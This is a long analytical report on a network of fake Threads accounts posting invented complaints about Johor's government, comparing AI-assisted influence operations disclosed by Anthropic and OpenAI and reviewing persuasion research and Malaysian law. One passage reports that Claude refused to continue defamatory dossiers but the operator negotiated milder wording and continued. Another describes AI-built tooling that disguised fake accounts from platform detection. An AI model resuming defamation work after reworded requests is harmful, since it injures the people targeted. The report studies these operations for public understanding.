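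But repetition does not rule out AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis had one model write posts for 100 simulated Telegram channels, the posts were about 40 times as similar in meaning, on their measure, as those of real channels. In some of the campaigns they inserted, 3–6% of the posts were also word-for-word duplicates, because the model had failed to rewrite the original text and the software had used it unchanged. A faulty AI system could therefore produce some posts that look copied from a template.

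The company names might be a better clue if somebody published all of them. "Snoring Doughnut Dragon" looks like the product of three word lists. With 20 words in each list, a program could make 8,000 names, and in 200 posts each word would appear about ten times, so "Snoring" and "Dragon" would recur in other combinations. A chatbot would be less likely to reuse words so evenly, though it might repeat some of them often. An analyst could also replace the towns, prices, projects and companies with placeholders, as in the example of A and B, and count how many different sentences remained. If only four or five remained from 200 posts, a template would be the simplest explanation, although the operator could still have asked a chatbot to write the template and the word lists.

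## Who runs such networks: evidence from other operations

Nobody appears to have publicly named the operator of the Johor network by early December 2026. The best evidence of who runs such a network is login records, software, contracts and payments, and investigators have obtained some of this evidence in other cases. But when a contractor ran the accounts, they have often identified the contractor but not the client.

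The most useful comparison is the Malaysian operation that Anthropic disclosed on 10 September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how somebody used the company's AI model, Claude, to build and run a commercial service for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia.

### What the operator built with Claude

The operator presented the service as a defensive tool for countering disinformation, although much of it was designed to produce disinformation.

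To profile voters, the operator loaded census figures, election data and millions of voter records into a system covering all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, and used it to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. The operator had about 1,000 fake X accounts, or four or five per constituency, which were too few to easily exploit this much local data by posing as voters' neighbours.

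Another part managed the accounts, making each one look like a real user's for a while before putting it to work. To make it harder for X to notice that one operator controlled them all, it also regularly renewed the accounts' cookies and IP addresses, which websites use to recognise a browser and an internet connection. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that tracked likes and views. A user could set how many artificial views each target should receive.

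The fake news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, used software that copied stories from real Malaysian media, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under invented reporters' names. It also took stories from Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets, including Xinhua and Sputnik, and removed signs of their origin. Anthropic did not attribute the operation to either state. A fake news site needs a lot of copy and these outlets are an easy source of it, so their use is only weak evidence of a Chinese or Russian client.

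The operator also had Claude work on dossiers that were made to look like intelligence reports and contained false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. When Claude looked for evidence to support allegations against named people, it found none. It identified one document as material for political defamation and refused to continue, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on with the project. Anthropic eventually banned the account.

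### How Anthropic identified the seller

A social media company usually discovers an operation from the operation's posts. An AI company may see it earlier, because the operator asks the model to write the code, plans and sales material. Anthropic detected the Malaysian operation through its own monitoring of Claude. It then mapped the rest of the operation using the web domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts it had found.

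This led it to the Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. Anthropic said it had found "clear links" to the company, which it said sold access to the platform. In its own documents, the operator advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". But Anthropic did not explain what the links were, so their strength is unclear. A company payment card on the Claude account would be strong evidence, while a company name in a document would be weaker because anyone can type one.

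The company that responded in Turkey, which 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) called BBS Teknoloji, denied involvement. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, it said the accusation arose from a similarity of names. If so, Anthropic may have meant a different company, and both Anthropic and the company that issued the denial could be telling the truth. Outsiders cannot resolve this without seeing the evidence for the links. The attribution is still much better founded than any guess about who was behind the Johor complaints, because Anthropic could read what the operator had asked Claude to do.

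Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully in another case, which involved about 70 fake news sites aimed at readers on six continents. The domains had been registered from France within ten weeks, and all the sites ran from a single deployment, which connected them to one operator. The sites once published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and suspected that one or more of the agency's customers had an interest in the conflict, but could not confirm who they were.

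Anthropic linked an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, to United Arab Emirates government officials with high confidence. The operator had given Claude a file of standing instructions that named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. In three Iranian cases, the operators hid their location with VPNs but told Claude where they worked, and their documents carried the branding of state institutions. Someone who could see only the resulting posts would not have seen the standing instructions or the conversations.

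### Whom the Malaysian operation favoured and how far it spread

Anthropic saw a request in the operation for one million artificial views on Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's account, made in his support. With 1,000 fake accounts, each would have to supply 1,000 views. The operator's dashboards also showed millions of likes or views for a senior government official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

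Anwar may not have made the request or known about it. A supporter could have ordered the views, or the vendor could have chosen a prominent account to impress a possible customer. The operator sought a contract with the MCMC, which gives the vendor explanation some support, because a company that wants government business has a reason to demonstrate its product in the government's favour. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator won the contract. The approach does not show that anyone at the MCMC wanted fake accounts, since the operator presented the platform as a defensive tool.

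According to 12punto, Anthropic found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government had ordered the operation. The Malaysian section of Anthropic's report does not include that statement, so it is unclear where 12punto got it. The report does not name a client.

Anthropic rated reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because its material appeared on several platforms but showed no sign of spreading among real communities. A YouTube channel linked to the operation had published one video. A million views on the dashboard would still fit this rating if they came from the operator's own accounts.

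### Who paid? The reaction in Malaysia

Malaysian politicians quickly asked who had commissioned the operation. Neow Choo Seong, communications director of Barisan Nasional, called for the MCMC, the police and the national cybersecurity agency to investigate together and identify the backers. He also asked why a private company had discovered the operation before the Malaysian authorities did, The Straits Times reported. UMNO, the largest party in Barisan, also wanted an investigation, according to *Siapa biayai 1,000 akaun palsu sasar Malaysia?* ("Who funded the 1,000 fake accounts targeting Malaysia?") (Asrol, 2026).

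These were reasonable questions, but Barisan also stood to gain by asking them, because the disclosure embarrassed the leader of a rival coalition in state elections. The UMNO politician Azalina Othman Said instead warned the public that many online comments may come from AI bots and do not necessarily represent majority opinion, according to The Straits Times' *‘Many comments don’t mean many people’* (2026).

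The MCMC denied any part in the activities and said it was reviewing Anthropic's report and seeking clarification. It was the natural body to investigate, but the operator had tried to sell to it. A police-led inquiry would have been easier to trust on that point, even if the regulator had done nothing wrong.

Wan Saiful Wan Jan, an opposition member from Perikatan Nasional, raised the allegation about fake online support for Anwar in parliament on 21 October, during the debate on the 2027 budget. Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of Anwar's party, PKR, declined to say whether the prime minister should respond. He said it was for "the parties involved" to explain, according to Mazrul (2026), in *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*. The exchange added no evidence about who had made the request or paid for the service.

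By then the allegation had grown somewhat. Anthropic had described one request in support of the prime minister. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) described the whole operation as supporting him, and Mazrul referred to allegations linking the prime minister to an effort to create fake support for himself. Mazrul's version comes close to naming a client, which Anthropic had not done. Something similar could easily happen in Johor, where readers who learn whom the posts damaged might assume that one of his rivals paid for them.

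### A political client in Malaysia

The four main explanations for the Johor posts can overlap. For example, a vendor might have tested its accounts for a political client, or a foreign state might have hired a business. No source connects the Istanbul company with the Johor posts. Both have a link to Malaysia, but the country has so many fake accounts that this is very weak evidence of a common operator.

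A domestic client is an obvious possibility because the complaints made the state government look wasteful or negligent. The coming national election is a possible motive, though a rather distant one. The accounts' apparent location outside Malaysia does not rule out a domestic client. Outside researchers had first suspected China in the 2022 case that Meta linked to the Malaysian police.

In a case from Kenya, one operator had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts that were supposed to look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic concluded that the operation was probably Kenyan and plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but it could not identify the organisation responsible. Someone in Malaysia who wanted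 200 complaints about Johor might therefore be able to use a marketing agency instead of a specialist in political manipulation.

It is harder to explain why a client would want these particular complaints. Johor has real potholes, floods and late projects, while invented projects gave Onn Hafiz an easy answer and a reason to call the police. The contractor may have done poor work. A contractor paid per post has little reason to write good posts if nobody checks them, and a client who only receives a count of posts may never read the company names.

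A payment from the client to the operator would be the best evidence for this explanation, particularly if messages showed what the money was for. Meta may not have a record of one, because ordinary posts on Threads are free. The network in the 2022 case left billing records because it had bought advertising. Investigators would probably have to use Meta's login data to find the operator first, then look for the client in the operator's bank records and messages. That could be slow if the operator is abroad.

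### A vendor testing or demonstrating its product

A software test would explain the strange names better than a political campaign does. Suppose a vendor wanted to know whether its software could open 200 accounts, publish local-looking complaints and avoid removal by Meta. It would not need anyone to believe the complaints. Invented companies would be useful, because a search for "Snoring Doughnut Dragon" would return almost only the test posts. The vendor could count how many posts survived and how many views they got without mixing them up with real complaints.

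A test would also explain the small number of accounts and their lack of followers. But it does not explain very well why the vendor would choose a real state government as the subject, since complaints about an invented shop would test the same software with less risk of a police report. A vendor looking for Malaysian political customers would have more reason to choose Johor, but the absurd company names would make the posts a poor advertisement. A private trial is therefore more plausible than a demonstration for a customer, unless the customer only wanted to see that the posts appeared.

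The Istanbul operation is only partly comparable. It shows that a vendor can build a system for Malaysia and pursue official business there, apparently without a known customer. But its operator worked to make accounts look real before using them. Most of the Johor accounts had no followers, which suggests less preparation, although an account can have a long posting history and still have no followers.

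The accounts' other posts could help test this explanation. If the same accounts, or others using the same template, had complained about imaginary projects in Brazil or Kenya, a vendor's trial would become much more likely than a Malaysian client's campaign. Sales documents or a dashboard listing the Johor posts as a demonstration would be even stronger evidence.

If the operator used a commercial chatbot, the provider may also have records of it. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Anthropic matched text written by Claude with a published Telegram post that had about 2,000 views. A name as unusual as "Snoring Doughnut Dragon" should be easy to find in such records, if they still exist, and the surrounding requests might show what the operator was trying to do. If the search found nothing, the operator may have used a simple template, but it could also have run an AI model on its own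 computer.

### A business seeking engagement or accounts to sell

Some operators use political subjects only because people react to them. For example, AAP FactCheck examined Vietnam-linked pages that published false stories about Australian politicians, apparently to earn advertising money. Such operators need stories that attract attention, and it makes little difference to them whom the stories harm.

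Anger about wasted public money could attract attention in Johor too. The repetitive wording fits a business that wants to produce posts cheaply, and such a business might well operate from abroad, as the accounts appear to. But to make money from advertising, the operator has to get readers to a page that carries adverts or earn a share of the platform's revenue. No published report mentions links in the Johor posts, and accounts without followers would earn little from views. A business looking for readers would probably write about a celebrity or a football club rather than a nonexistent building in one Malaysian state.

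Fraud is a related possibility. It was the motive behind February's fake TikTok accounts, which the MCMC took down along with their linked websites, according to Malay Mail. But a complaint about a road contains no request to the reader, so fraud is a poor explanation for the Threads posts unless the accounts were meant for a later scam.

The operator could also have been preparing accounts for sale. An account with some local posts may look more convincing to a buyer, or to a platform's detection software, than an empty one. The complaints would then be filler, and the operator would have no reason to care if a company's name was ridiculous. This would explain the carelessness about as well as a software test would. But accusing a government of wasting hundreds of millions of ringgit is a risky way to make accounts look ordinary, because it is more likely to attract the police than posts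 about food or the weather.

The accounts' later activity would help to decide between these commercial motives. Accounts that changed their names and began to promote investments, or appeared in a seller's catalogue, would point to a trade in accounts. Meta could also see whether the accounts had moved to a new device or email address. If Meta removed all the accounts soon after they were exposed, outsiders might never see that evidence and would depend on Meta to publish what it had found.

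### A foreign state

States hire companies to post about other countries' local disputes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts opposing data centre construction in the United States. The operators wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thought they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government. A foreign state's involvement may therefore consist of a regional office hiring a contractor, and the resulting posts need not look sophisticated.

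In August 2026 X said that a Chinese bot farm had 200,000 accounts, of which only about 200 had opposed AI data centres, Engadget reported. Someone who found only those 200 might have mistaken them for a small campaign by people with a single grievance. The accounts that CNA counted in the Johor case might likewise be a small part of a larger network that posted mostly about other subjects. A bot farm's location in China would also not establish that the Chinese state had hired it.

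There is little evidence that a foreign state was behind the Johor posts. The accounts' apparent location is consistent with one, but equally consistent with a foreign contractor or account seller. Nobody has reported that the posts praised another country, attacked Malaysia's foreign policy or repeated a foreign government's arguments. The political interest was clearer in the state-linked cases that Anthropic described. For example, an operation in the Central African Republic promoted Russia and attacked France, and the UAE operation targeted critics of the UAE's conduct in Sudan. A foreign government would gain nothing obvious from complaints about a company called Snoring Doughnut Dragon, although a badly supervised contractor could produce them for a state as easily as for a local politician.

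If Meta found that the Johor accounts shared devices or login details with a known state-run network, the case for state involvement would be much stronger. But a contractor might use the same equipment for several clients, so investigators would still need an instruction, contract or payment linking the state to the Johor work specifically.

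## Whether networks of fake accounts change opinions

Whoever ran the Johor accounts, their posts could have hurt the state government only if people saw them, believed them and then thought or acted differently. View counts measure a post's reach. Researchers would need a survey to find out whether readers believed it, and evidence of votes, donations or other actions to find out whether the belief changed what they did. They would also need to compare readers with people who never saw the post, because opinions of a government change for many reasons.

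*Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues that the only rigorous measure of digital influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. Very few operations have been tested this way, and nobody has published such a test for Johor. Investigators usually measure reach instead, because they can observe it.

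### The Breakout Scale

The Breakout Scale, which Anthropic applied to the Istanbul firm's operation, is the best-known way to rank operations by reach. Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network analysis company Graphika, devised it in 2020 so that investigators could compare operations as soon as they found them, without knowing the operators' goals. The lower categories depend on how many platforms and communities the content reaches, and the upper ones on who repeats it. The table gives the criteria from Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* and the evidence from Johor.

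| Category | Criterion | Johor posts |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Fits what is known: posts on Threads, mostly from accounts without followers |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Possible, but nobody has reported it |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Nobody has reported it |
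| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | News outlets covered the posts as suspicious or false |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Onn Hafiz publicised the posts in order to dispute them |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The state government went to the police and the MCMC |

Category One is the best provisional rating. It could rise to Category Two if view counts or replies from real users showed that the posts had reached separate groups of people on Threads.

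A police report is a concrete action, so a literal reading of the last row would put 200 obscure accounts in Category Six, the top of the scale. Any operation could then reach that category as soon as its target complained about it. It seems more sensible to count only the actions of people who believed the content, such as an auditor who opened an inquiry into an imaginary bus station. The same applies to news coverage. More people probably heard about the imaginary projects from CNA and other outlets than from Threads, but they heard at the same time that the claims were doubtful.

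An operation with a low rating may still have persuaded people. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale avoids the need to measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that try to go viral and misses those that build relationships. For example, a fake account that spent a year in a residents' group and changed the minds of a dozen members would stay in Category One. The Johor accounts do not look like an attempt to build relationships, since most had no followers.

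An earlier Malaysian network, which Meta linked to the Malaysian police in 2022, had a larger audience. It had 596 Facebook accounts and 180 pages, and about 427,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, according to SoyaCincau's *Facebook takes down massive internet troll farm in Malaysia* (2022). Some of those followers may have been fake too, and following a page doesn't mean believing it, but the operators could expect somebody to see their posts.

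### What AI can do in a conversation

Much of the recent alarm about AI and public opinion comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

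Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with one model and 3.6 points (52%) with another. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. That is a lot for a short text, and it is the study's most relevant result for social media posts.

The study probably overstates what a Threads post can do. Its participants were paid to take part and were shown the message, while a Threads user can scroll past a post in a second. A 500-character post also holds less than half as many words as the study's messages. Those messages argued about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy without learning that anything is false, whereas the Johor posts depended on readers accepting that a particular project existed.

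The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Across the instructions the researchers gave them, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. One of the most persuasive models made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to concentrate on facts. A Johor complaint made perhaps three, about the project, its price and the company. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which suggests that the voter records in the Istanbul firm's system may have been less useful than the firm's sales material implied.

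*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, which compared AI with skilled people over 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and held the AI to about 55 words a message and a delay of about 92 seconds. The number of checkable claims the AI made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12.

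The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied to them. Even people who were paying attention were therefore poor at noticing false claims, so Johor's residents may have believed that some of the invented projects were real.

The same study also measured how long the effects lasted and whether they extended to behaviour. Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable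 effect on a new decision to donate.

These results are impressive, but the participants had agreed to take part. The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments on political attitudes lasted 14 minutes, giving the AI time to answer objections and find out what the other person cared about. An unknown account on Threads first has to get the reader's attention, usually with a single post, and the reader can see that its profile is empty. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether many people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

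### AI-written articles and repeated posts

Two studies come closer to what influence operations publish. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using a language model to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the model's notes and instructions sometimes appeared in the published text. Among 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, the site published 2.4 times as many per day after the change as in its busier earlier period. Something else could also have changed at the site that month, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

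To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main arguments. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Professional partisan writers had written most of the older articles, so AI had matched a fairly high standard.

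DC Weekly's most successful false story was that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. The operators crafted it carefully instead of using routine AI copy, and the rest of the site served largely to make it look like real news. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress, which would put it in Category Five. The Johor network had no convincing front like this, and no prominent person is known to have repeated its claims as true.

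The experiment closest to the Johor case is in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, by Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025). They used posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. Some of the 1,200 participants saw several copies of the same text, others saw versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and a control group saw unrelated posts.

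Neither kind of repetition clearly made people believe the false claims. On a six-point scale, the paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate for the copied posts was 0.006. The paraphrased posts made people think that more of the public accepted the campaign's story. The copied posts seemed to do the same to a lesser degree, but that effect, and the difference between the two kinds of posts, could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw the copied posts were less willing to share them than the control group was to share the posts it saw.

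Onn Hafiz said the Johor posts used nearly identical sentences, so they resemble the copied version, which performed worse. But the rise in perceived agreement was larger among people who knew little about the subject, and Johor residents knew little about these projects because the projects did not exist. Dash and colleagues also point out that repetition works best on claims that people have no settled view about. Their participants mostly disbelieved the claims from the start, whereas a resident might have no opinion on whether the state was building a swimming pool in Muar.

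### False majorities

A network might also change minds by making an opinion look popular. People give some weight to what others seem to think, often for good reason, and someone running fake accounts can exploit this without a good argument. Azalina Othman Said warned about this tactic in September.

Several experiments in 2026 put people into groups with AI agents, programs that take part in a discussion on their own. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), each participant joined a chat with three agents and recorded their opinion and their confidence in it after every round. Some participants faced three agents who all disagreed with them. Others had two agents who agreed with them and one who disagreed. In another version, the dissenting agent gradually won over the other two. This last arrangement is the most interesting for influence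 operations, because an operator with enough accounts could make some of them appear to change their minds, as well as fake a majority.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of AI agents in groups that had to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large part of the group. This seems to conflict with earlier research, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. The results may differ because people resist a machine as a partner in a joint task more than they resist an argument they know a machine wrote.

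*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) arranged people, AI agents or both on a grid of 25 positions. Participants read three to five opinions from neighbouring positions, chose the one that best represented the group and rewrote it for the next round. This shows how a view might spread through a network, but participants could choose an opinion as representative without holding it themselves.

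All of these groups were small, and everyone in them had a reason to read what the others wrote. A false majority on Threads works only if the same person sees several of the posts. If 200 complaints each reached a different reader, each reader would see a single, isolated complaint.

### The Russian campaign of 2016

The Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 US election is the usual example of an operation that reached a huge audience. It employed about 400 people, published almost 1,000 items a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million users on Facebook, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still disagree about what the campaign achieved.

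The most direct evidence comes from Twitter. A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* by Gregory Eady and colleagues linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. The same people answered questions several times during 2016, so the researchers could test whether exposure to Russian posts was related to changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They found no meaningful relationship.

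The pattern of exposure helps to explain this. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the people most exposed were mainly strong Republicans, who could hardly have moved further towards the candidate the Russian campaign favoured. Ordinary political posts also far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

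The study covered Twitter but not Facebook or Instagram, and its sample of 1,500 could miss a small effect that might matter in a close election. It was observational, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. It also could not measure indirect effects, such as the news coverage the campaign attracted.

Later experiments avoided the problem of unlike groups by assigning people to messages at random, and they showed that political text can change opinions when people read it closely. The lack of a detectable effect in 2016 therefore doesn't mean that voters are immune to propaganda. More likely, most people saw too little of it, among too much else, and those who saw a lot already agreed with it.

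### The argument about AI swarms

Some researchers think that AI will remove the weaknesses of the older campaigns. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, first circulated in 2025, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn of large groups of AI accounts that pursue a common aim with little human supervision. Each account would have a lasting identity and keep a memory of its earlier conversations. The accounts would vary their tone and wording, test which messages worked and adjust within minutes. The researchers think the main danger is a false consensus that people mistake for the independent opinion of their neighbours. They also worry about coordinated harassment, and about swarms filling the web with text that later AI models will train on.

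Parts of this argument have good support. Wack and colleagues found that a real propaganda site produced much more after it adopted AI, with no clear loss of persuasiveness. Dash and colleagues' results suggest that varied wording can create an impression of agreement, which a swarm would aim to do. A swarm account could also turn a post into a conversation by replying at once, and repeatedly, to a Threads user who objected. That would bring the exchange closer to the conditions in which AI persuades best. The 500-character limit would keep its messages fairly short, but the slowed-down AI in the 2026 experiments also wrote short messages and did as well as coached debaters.

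Sceptics reply that most operations lacked readers, not good text. In October 2020 Twitter announced the removal of 926 accounts that it attributed to the Thai army. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that they had few followers, very little engagement and no relevant traction with real users, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. OpenAI similarly attributed the impact of operations that used ChatGPT, including one tied to the Russian network Rybar, more to the accounts' reach and coordination than to the text, as reported in Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. The Straits Times reported that there was no evidence that the 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia had affected any election.

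Sceptics can also point out that the effects fade quickly. If an operation moved someone's opinion by 13 points in January and only two points remained by autumn, it would have to keep reaching that person. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results are often cited as a reason for alarm, accept much of this. They note that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more for mass persuasion.

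The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI accounts can cheaply attract real followers and conversation partners. The experiments cannot settle this, because the researchers supplied the audience. Old networks with no audience are also weak evidence against swarms, since their accounts could not hold thousands of conversations at once. The best test would be a field study that tracked AI accounts from their first post and counted how many real people followed and replied to them. Such a study would be hard to run ethically without telling those people.

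The Johor case provides little evidence about whether swarms change opinions. The accounts apparently repeated themselves, attracted few followers and complained about a company called Snoring Doughnut Dragon. An adaptive system trying to persuade people would presumably have stopped using that name after the first few posts.

### How many people could 200 accounts reach?

The table below gives a rough calculation of what the Johor posts would have needed to achieve to matter. Every input is an illustrative assumption except the approximate number of accounts and the size of the electorate. Johor had about 2.6 million registered voters at the 2022 state election, and the number has probably grown a little since. The calculation assumes that Johor voters accounted for half of all views and that each voter who saw any of the posts saw two.

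| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Posts per account | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Views per post | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Total views | 8,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Views by Johor voters | 4,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Johor voters reached | 2,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Share of the electorate | 0.08% | 1% | 10% |

The result depends mostly on views per post, the hardest input to guess. For accounts without followers, 20 views seems more realistic than 500, but Threads can recommend a post from an unknown account, and one popular post could get more views than all the others combined. If a small group of users saw most of the posts, as happened on Twitter in 2016, the posts would have reached fewer people than the table shows.

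Even on the generous assumption that the posts moved each of these voters by seven points out of 100, as much as the 200-word messages did in the 2025 study, average opinion across the electorate would shift by only about 0.07 points in the middle case and 0.7 in the high case. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people could not detect either shift. The effect would probably shrink long before a national election in the second half of 2027.

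An effect can be larger in one area than the average suggests. Johor's 56 state seats have about 46,000 voters each, so 25,000 readers in a single seat would be more than half its voters. For readers to be that concentrated, the posts would have had to focus on one area, and Threads would have had to show them mainly to people there. No published account suggests that either happened.

The calculation also leaves out readers who matter for reasons other than their votes. A post that tags a politician may have an effect even if only one person in the politician's office sees it. The clearest change in behaviour so far is that the Johor government checked the claims, went to the police and the regulator, and issued a public statement. If its staff now give less attention to complaints from new accounts with no followers, that will harm real residents who have just joined Threads to report a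 broken drain.

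## What Malaysian authorities and Meta can do

A search of English- and Malay-language news on 6 December 2026 found no announcement from the police, the MCMC or Meta about the Johor accounts. Twenty days had passed since Onn Hafiz's Facebook post, and nine since CNA published its investigation. No later report has said whether Meta removed the accounts or whether they are still online.

This silence is only weak evidence that nobody acted. The police may not want to discuss an open investigation, and Meta removes most fake accounts without announcing it. But the authorities have moved much faster in other Johor cases. In February, the MCMC took down the 12 TikTok accounts and the websites they linked to within four days of Khairin-Nisa Ismail's police report, according to Malay Mail. In May, Onn Hafiz asked the police and the MCMC to act against a TikTok account that used AI to degrade the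 King's image, according to Bernama's *Johor Govt Urges Immediate Action Over Fake TikTok Account Insulting King* (2026). MLex's *Malaysia orders TikTok to act over offensive AI content targeting royals* (2026) reported that the MCMC announced a formal legal demand to TikTok the same day for failing to remove such content promptly.

Both TikTok cases were easier to act on than the Threads posts. The February accounts were used to steal personal data, and the other case involved insults to the monarchy, which are among the things Malaysian authorities pursue hardest. For the Threads posts, officials first have to decide whether a false complaint about a building breaks any law.

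The state government cannot decide that itself, because online content is a federal matter. The MCMC comes under the federal communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, whose party, PKR, competes in Johor with Barisan, the coalition of the menteri besar, Onn Hafiz. The regulator is therefore somewhat less likely to do Onn Hafiz a favour, although Barisan is also part of the federal government.

Fahmi's August figure of more than 8,410 fake accounts is a poor measure of how well enforcement works, because it counts accounts identified, not removed. The Star reported that the MCMC was still working with platforms to remove the accounts it had flagged, but did not say how many had been removed. Fahmi gave the figure at PKR's national congress without breaking it down by platform, so outsiders cannot check how many of the accounts were really fake.

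### The law as it stands

Malaysian law has separate rules for the person who writes a post and the platform that carries it. The table shows the main ones as of late 2026.

| | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act | Online Safety Act 2025 | Platform licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who posts | Licensed platforms and network companies | Social media and messaging services with at least 8 million users in Malaysia |
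| Content | Obscene, indecent, false, menacing or grossly offensive posts, if the sender intends to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone | Nine kinds of harmful content, including financial fraud and incitement to violence | None of its own, but a licence brings other duties with it |
| Maximum penalty | RM500,000 and two years in prison | RM10 million | RM500,000 and five years in prison for operating unlicensed, when the scheme began in January 2025 |
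| Reach abroad | Difficult to enforce against someone who posts from another country | Covers foreign platforms, but not the people who post on them | Covers foreign platforms, but not the people who post on them |

Section 233 is the law Malaysian authorities use most often against online speech, according to CIJ Malaysia (2025), a press freedom group. Amendments that took effect in February 2025 changed "offensive" to "grossly offensive", raised the maximum fine tenfold and doubled the prison term. They also added an offence of sending prohibited content to commit fraud, Conventus Law reported. The fraud offence would fit the February TikTok accounts well, but it would be a poor fit for the Threads posts.

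### Would section 233 cover the Johor posts?

What Malaysian authorities and Meta can do depends largely on a court case about a genuine complaint. In June 2020 Heidy Quah, a human rights activist, wrote on Facebook about cramped conditions and poor health precautions at immigration detention centres during the Covid-19 pandemic. Prosecutors charged her under section 233 in July 2021. The trial court discharged her in April 2022, but she had also asked the courts to remove the words "offensive" and "annoy" from the section. The Court of Appeal removed them in August 2025.

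The government appealed, and in February 2026 the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest court, restored both words in *Kerajaan Malaysia v Heidy Quah Gaik Li* (2026). It also ruled that the authorities should never have prosecuted Quah, because her post consisted of facts and opinions that the constitution protects, as Bernama reported.

The judges narrowed the offence by focusing on intent. According to *The Intent Test*, an analysis by the Malaysian law firm LHAG, prosecutors now have to show that the sender's dominant purpose was to cause real emotional distress or psychological harm. The content of the post cannot prove this by itself, so prosecutors need evidence from the surrounding circumstances. A post made for political debate, satire or the public interest is not an offence, even if it offends people.

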